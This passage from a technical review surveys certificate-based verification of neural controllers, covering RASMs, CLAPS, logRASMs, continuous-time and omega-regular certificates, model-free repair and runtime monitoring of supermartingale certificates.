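| 30 | 6 | 7 |
| 40 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 |

No run succeeded without pre-training. With it, success depended on training the controller further in only 3 of 40 cases. In one failed run, the expected decrease condition held everywhere except at one point near a corner. The loss averages over all points, so one violation barely raises it. According to the paper, fixing that point would have required both networks to change across the whole state space, which gradient descent is unlikely to achieve.

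The reach-avoid paper reports more encouraging results. It tests controllers pre-trained for only 20 PPO iterations instead of 100. With the controller fixed, the algorithm failed to find a certificate for any of the three tasks. When it also trained the controller, it certified 96.7% for the 2D system after four iterations of the loop and 80.9% for collision avoidance after three, but it still failed on the pendulum.

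The paper describes this as repairing unsafe controllers, but a failed search for a certificate does not show that a controller was unsafe, so some of the improvement may have come from making the controller easier to certify. The paper also reports the best probability found for each task, while the workshop paper counts successes over ten seeds, so readers cannot tell from these results how reliable the repair is.

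The 96.7% is higher than the 93.3% certified for the 2D system after five times as much pre-training, so more pre-training does not always lead to a better certified result. In the sRSM experiments, training was more stable when the controller stayed fixed for the first three iterations. The pendulum run took four iterations, so its controller and certificate trained together only in the fourth.

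## How far has the method been extended, and what limits it?

The certified tasks described so far are short and have two state variables, a known model and certified probabilities below 97%. Later work by Žikelić and others addresses each of these limits, with uneven success.

### Long tasks

Reinforcement learning struggles with tasks that have many stages. Žikelić and colleagues therefore built CLAPS (Compositional Learning for Probabilistic Specifications), which splits a long task into short ones. The user writes the task in SPECTRL, a language that combines reach-avoid tasks in sequence ("first A, then B") or as alternatives ("A or B"). CLAPS then proceeds as follows:

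1. Translate the task into a graph without cycles. Each node is a region of states, and each edge is the reach-avoid task of getting from one region to the next.
2. Give the starting region the probability 1.
3. Work through the other regions in order. For each incoming edge, search for the highest probability that the RASM algorithm can certify, and multiply it by the probability of the region where the edge starts. Keep the best product.
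4. If the final region's probability is at least the required p, return the controllers along the best path. The system follows each one until it reaches the next region, then switches.

CLAPS skips edges from any region whose probability has already dropped below p, which saves training time. Multiplying the edges' bounds does not require the stages to be independent, because each bound holds from every state in its edge's starting region, wherever the previous controller arrives.

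The test environment is a square of nine rooms. An agent subject to random noise has to get from the bottom left room to the top right one without touching a wall. A controller trained for the whole route sometimes hit a wall, and the direct method certified nothing. With a limit of four hours per edge, CLAPS found this route:

| Stage | Certified probability |
|---|---|
| Bottom left to middle left | 72.3% |
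| Middle left to middle right | 61.5% |
| Middle right to top right | 74.5% |
| Whole route | 33.0% |

The total is low because the three bounds are multiplied together, which compounds any slack in them. If each stage actually succeeded 99% of the time, the route would succeed about 97% of the time, but the certified figure would still be 33%. In the runs plotted in the paper, the agent never touches a wall. Each bound must also allow for the worst entry point into its region, even if the agent rarely arrives there.

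Splitting a task can weaken the guarantee because the probabilities of the edges are multiplied. The trip from the bottom left room to the bottom right one has a certified probability of 57.7% as a single edge. When it is split into two edges of one room each, the certified probability is 75.1% × 71.4%, or 53.6%. To guarantee 90% for a whole route, each edge needs about 96.5% if the route has three edges and about 99% if it has ten.

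### Higher probabilities at a lower cost

The higher the threshold p, the steeper the RASM and the finer the grid it needs. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, reduce the slope by training the network to represent the logarithm of a RASM. The new function V, called a logRASM, must be at most 0 on the initial states and at least log λ on the unsafe ones, with λ = 1/(1 − p) as before. Outside the target, wherever V is below log λ, it must satisfy

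log E[exp(V after one step)] ≤ V(x) − ε.

Taking exponentials of both sides shows that exp(V) shrinks on average by the factor e^(−ε), which is the proportional decrease that defines a multiplicative RASM. The logRASM is therefore a new way to represent a known certificate, and its advantage is that it uses smaller numbers.

Suppose that some initial and unsafe states are 0.3 apart, as in the pendulum task, and that p is 99.9999%. An ordinary RASM has to rise by almost a million over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 3.3 million. A logRASM has to rise by only 13.8, so its minimum Lipschitz constant is about 46. If L_f = L_π = 1, the ordinary RASM needs a mesh below 0.0000001. If the logRASM has the minimum constant and falls by 0.1 per step, it allows a mesh of about 0.0007.

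The logarithm of an average of exponentials is never below the plain average, so the network must meet a stricter decrease condition than if V itself only had to fall on average. Badings and colleagues found, however, that the smaller threshold matters more in practice.

They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks, using norms that weight the neurons in each layer differently. Their verifier refines the grid only at points where refinement could turn a failed check into a pass.

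With these changes, Badings and colleagues consistently verified probabilities as high as 99.9999%. That allows one failure in a million runs, while the earlier RASM results allowed one in 10 to 15. Bounds this high would also remove most of the weakness of CLAPS, because three edges at 99.9999% multiply to 99.9997%. But the grid still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Continuous time

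All these certificates cover the system only at separate time steps, but a physical machine also moves between them. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, show that this matters even for a very simple system. If a displacement shrinks continuously at a rate of one half per second, on average 61% of it remains after one second, compared with 50% in the corresponding model with one-second steps.

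They describe the system by a stochastic differential equation, in which noise acts at every instant. The average change of V over one step then becomes an average rate of change. For one state variable with drift f and noise strength g, this rate is

f · V′ + ½ · g² · V″.

The second term comes from the noise. Where V curves upwards, a random push one way raises V by more than an equal push the other way lowers it. The certificate requires the rate to stay below a negative bound outside the target. The verifier checks this with interval arithmetic and splits any cell that fails.

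Neustroev and colleagues certified two systems with two state variables each. Verification took an average of 15 seconds for a pendulum with a neural controller and 21 seconds for a model common in finance. The method takes the controller as given and trains only the certificate.

The certificate is meant to prove that the system reaches the target safely with at least a stated probability, and that it then stays there forever with at least a second stated probability. The first bound follows from the level bound on supermartingales, as for a RASM. The second has the same gap as the sRSM theorem, because the conditions don't constrain V in the innermost part of the target.

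The pendulum is an example of this gap. Noise of constant strength acts on its speed, so every second there is at least some fixed, nonzero chance that the noise pushes it out of the target region. Over unlimited time, the true probability that it stays is therefore 0.

### Tasks that never end

A reach-avoid task ends when the system reaches its target, but a patrol robot may have to keep visiting two stations for as long as it runs. *Omega-regular* specifications cover such requirements. They include everything engineers can write in linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard language for requirements over time.

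Their building block is a pair of sets, A and B. A run that visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often. The patrol has one pair per station, where A contains every state and B is that station. For stability, A is everything outside the region and B is empty, so the system may be outside only finitely often. If the rule depends on what happened earlier, a small automaton runs alongside the system to keep track of this, and the certificate is a function of both the system's state and the automaton's state.

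Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, gave the first certificate for the whole class, for probability 1. For each pair, it requires a nonnegative function that falls by at least ε on average in A outside B and never rises on average outside both sets. The function may change in any way in B. If a run stops visiting B, the function can no longer rise on average and loses at least ε on average at every visit to A. Since it cannot go below zero, the visits to A must stop too. For stability, the function also may not rise on average inside the region, which is the condition the sRSM lacks.

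The next step was to prove probabilities below 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a certificate for any omega-regular specification and any probability threshold p. Žikelić is a co-author, and his research statement calls the result a generalization of his earlier split between certain arrival and probable safety. At the same conference, CAV 2025, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy presented *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, which reaches the same goal by a different construction. Both papers call their certificate the first of its kind.

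Both methods search for polynomials instead of training neural networks, so they need systems and controllers that polynomials can describe. So far, they extend the theory behind Žikelić's neural controllers but not the controllers.

#### Does a certificate always exist?

A failed search could mean that no certificate of the chosen kind exists, even though the system meets its specification. A kind of certificate is "complete" if every system that meets its specification has one. *Complete ω-regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to illustrate that RSMs are incomplete. A gambler bets one dollar at a time on a coin flip and may borrow from the casino. The coin is fair unless the gambler is in debt, in which case it favors the house.

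A gambler with money is certain to fall into debt eventually, but the expected time until this happens is infinite. An RSM would prove that the expected time is finite, so no RSM can exist for this example.

The casino wants to know whether the gambler will eventually stay in debt forever. If the gambler wins 40% of the bets while in debt, the probability of ever getting out is at most 2/3. The probability of getting out ten times is then at most (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%, and the probability of getting out infinitely often is 0. The proof of the sRSM theorem is an attempt at the same argument, which works here because the 2/3 bound covers the gambler's whole future after falling into debt.

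Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues prove that every omega-regular specification can be split into reaching suitable regions with probability 1 and staying there with positive probability. From this they derive the first complete certificates for the class. If a system meets its specification with probability 1, a certificate exists that proves it. For lower probabilities, certificates can prove a bound as close to the true value as the user likes. The certificates cover only systems whose states can be listed one by one, such as whole-dollar amounts, which excludes the continuous states of a pendulum. Completeness also doesn't provide a practical way to find a certificate.

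#### Certificates from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may offer one way. Many of its algorithms estimate a value function, which gives the total reward a controller can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that with a suitable reward this function contains a certificate.

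The simplest case is a system that collects a reward of 1 at every step once it has reached a target that it never leaves. Let γ < 1 be the factor by which each step of delay reduces a reward. From a state exactly k steps away, the value is γ^k/(1 − γ). Subtracting it from the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), leaves

1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1),

which is a discounted count of the steps still to go. It falls as the system approaches the target, as a ranking function should.

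The theorem extends this to all omega-regular specifications, provided the controller satisfies the specification with probability 1 and certain expected waiting times have a common upper limit. The experiments used a 20-by-20 grid world and eight specifications. The value functions passed the certificate check for controllers that met the specification and failed it for the others. The grid was small enough for the researchers to compute the value functions exactly. With continuous states, a neural network would only approximate them, and a verifier would still have to check the result. According to the paper, no data-driven method yet exists for omega-regular certificates.

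### Systems without a model

The verifier cannot work if the function f is unknown and engineers can only run the system and observe it. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) replace the verifier with a monitor. The systems they study are deterministic and run in continuous time, so the certificates are Lyapunov functions for stability and barrier functions for safety.

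A barrier function B is at least 0 on the initial states and negative on the unsafe ones. B may fall no faster than a rate equal to its current value, so its fall slows as it nears 0 and it never becomes negative. The first monitor, CertPM, raises a warning if the system enters an unsafe state, if B becomes negative, or if B falls too fast between two successive observations. The second, PredPM, estimates the time until a violation and warns if it is too short.

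Monitoring the certificate has two advantages over monitoring for accidents. It gives earlier warning, because a car heading for a wall violates the certificate before it hits the wall. A finite run can also show that a Lyapunov function failed to decrease, whereas no finite run can show that a system is unstable.

The states that trigger warnings become new training data for the controller and the certificate, and the process repeats until the monitor finds no more violations. In one of the two test tasks, a drone had to fly among 1,024 others, and the repair started from a controller and a barrier function trained by an existing method. Yu and colleagues report that repair raised the controllers' safety rate on both tasks.

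This method no longer proves that the controller is safe. The monitor checks only the states that the system visits, so a repaired controller may still fail in others. The higher safety rate was measured in tests, and certificates were supposed to give stronger assurance than tests can.

### When the model is wrong

Even a complete proof covers only the modelled system, the assumed noise and the written specification. If the real motor is weaker than the model assumes, V may rise where the verifier proved that it falls. If the engineer leaves an obstacle out of the unsafe set, the car may hit it even though the proof is valid.

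Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, consider models in which some numbers, such as a failure rate, are known only within a range. They treat the unknown numbers as extra state variables that never change. A certificate for this larger system proves that the specification holds for every value in the range. However, the controller may depend on these numbers, in which case someone has to measure them before using it. The automated method requires polynomial systems, and the experiments use random walks.

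A model can also be wrong in ways that nobody anticipated. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, with Žikelić among the authors, therefore test the certificate while the real system runs. In a random system a single rise in V proves nothing, because V only has to fall on average. The monitor instead places bets against the certificate:

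- It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it at each step.
- It wins if V changes by more than the certificate allows on average, and loses otherwise.
- It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable probability of a false alarm.

As long as the certificate is valid, the monitor's wealth cannot grow on average, so it is a nonnegative supermartingale. By the level bound, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This bound, which is also used to prove a RASM correct, therefore limits false alarms.

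For example, a robot is expected to slip backwards on a quarter of its steps. If the monitor always stakes half its wealth, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, which averages to exactly 1 at the expected slip rate. If the ground gets slippery and the robot slips on half its steps, the wealth typically reaches the alarm level of 20 (for δ = 5%) after about 32 steps.

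The experiments changed the behavior of systems with known certificates. On 18 settings of conventional control systems, the best monitor, which gave more weight to past observations from nearby states, raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs. A monitor that weighted all observations equally raised one in 29.7%. On neural controllers and certificates from the logRASM work, the rates were 43.1% and 10.7%. For the neural systems, nobody computed exactly where the certificates failed, so some of the runs without an alarm may not have involved a violation.

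The monitors often miss weak violations of a certificate. In one system, Giacobbe and colleagues reduced the control input by 5%, which violated the certificate at every step, but each monitor raised an alarm in at most 19 of 50 runs. When they reduced the input by 20%, every monitor raised an alarm in all 50. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the certificate still holds. An alarm also doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because a system can remain safe after its certificate fails. The paper leaves how to respond to an alarm, such as by switching to a backup controller or retraining, to future work.

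### What Žikelić plans next

In his 2025 talk, Žikelić lists scale as "work in progress". The grid is the obvious obstacle to scaling, and he proposes splitting up the state space as well as the task. CLAPS splits only the task, so each of its edges still needs a grid over all the state variables.

In his December 2025 research statement, Žikelić names three further goals for neural control. The first is a single framework for a rich specification language, which he thinks could build on the omega-regular certificates. The second is handling systems with several agents, where a certificate would have to account for the other agents' choices. The third is reinforcement learning that produces both a controller and its certificate from data alone.

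The third goal is the hardest to reconcile with a guarantee. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee correctness for an unknown system without further assumptions about its dynamics. A certificate learned from data could make a controller safer in practice, but a proof would need at least a reliable bound on how the system behaves between the observed states.
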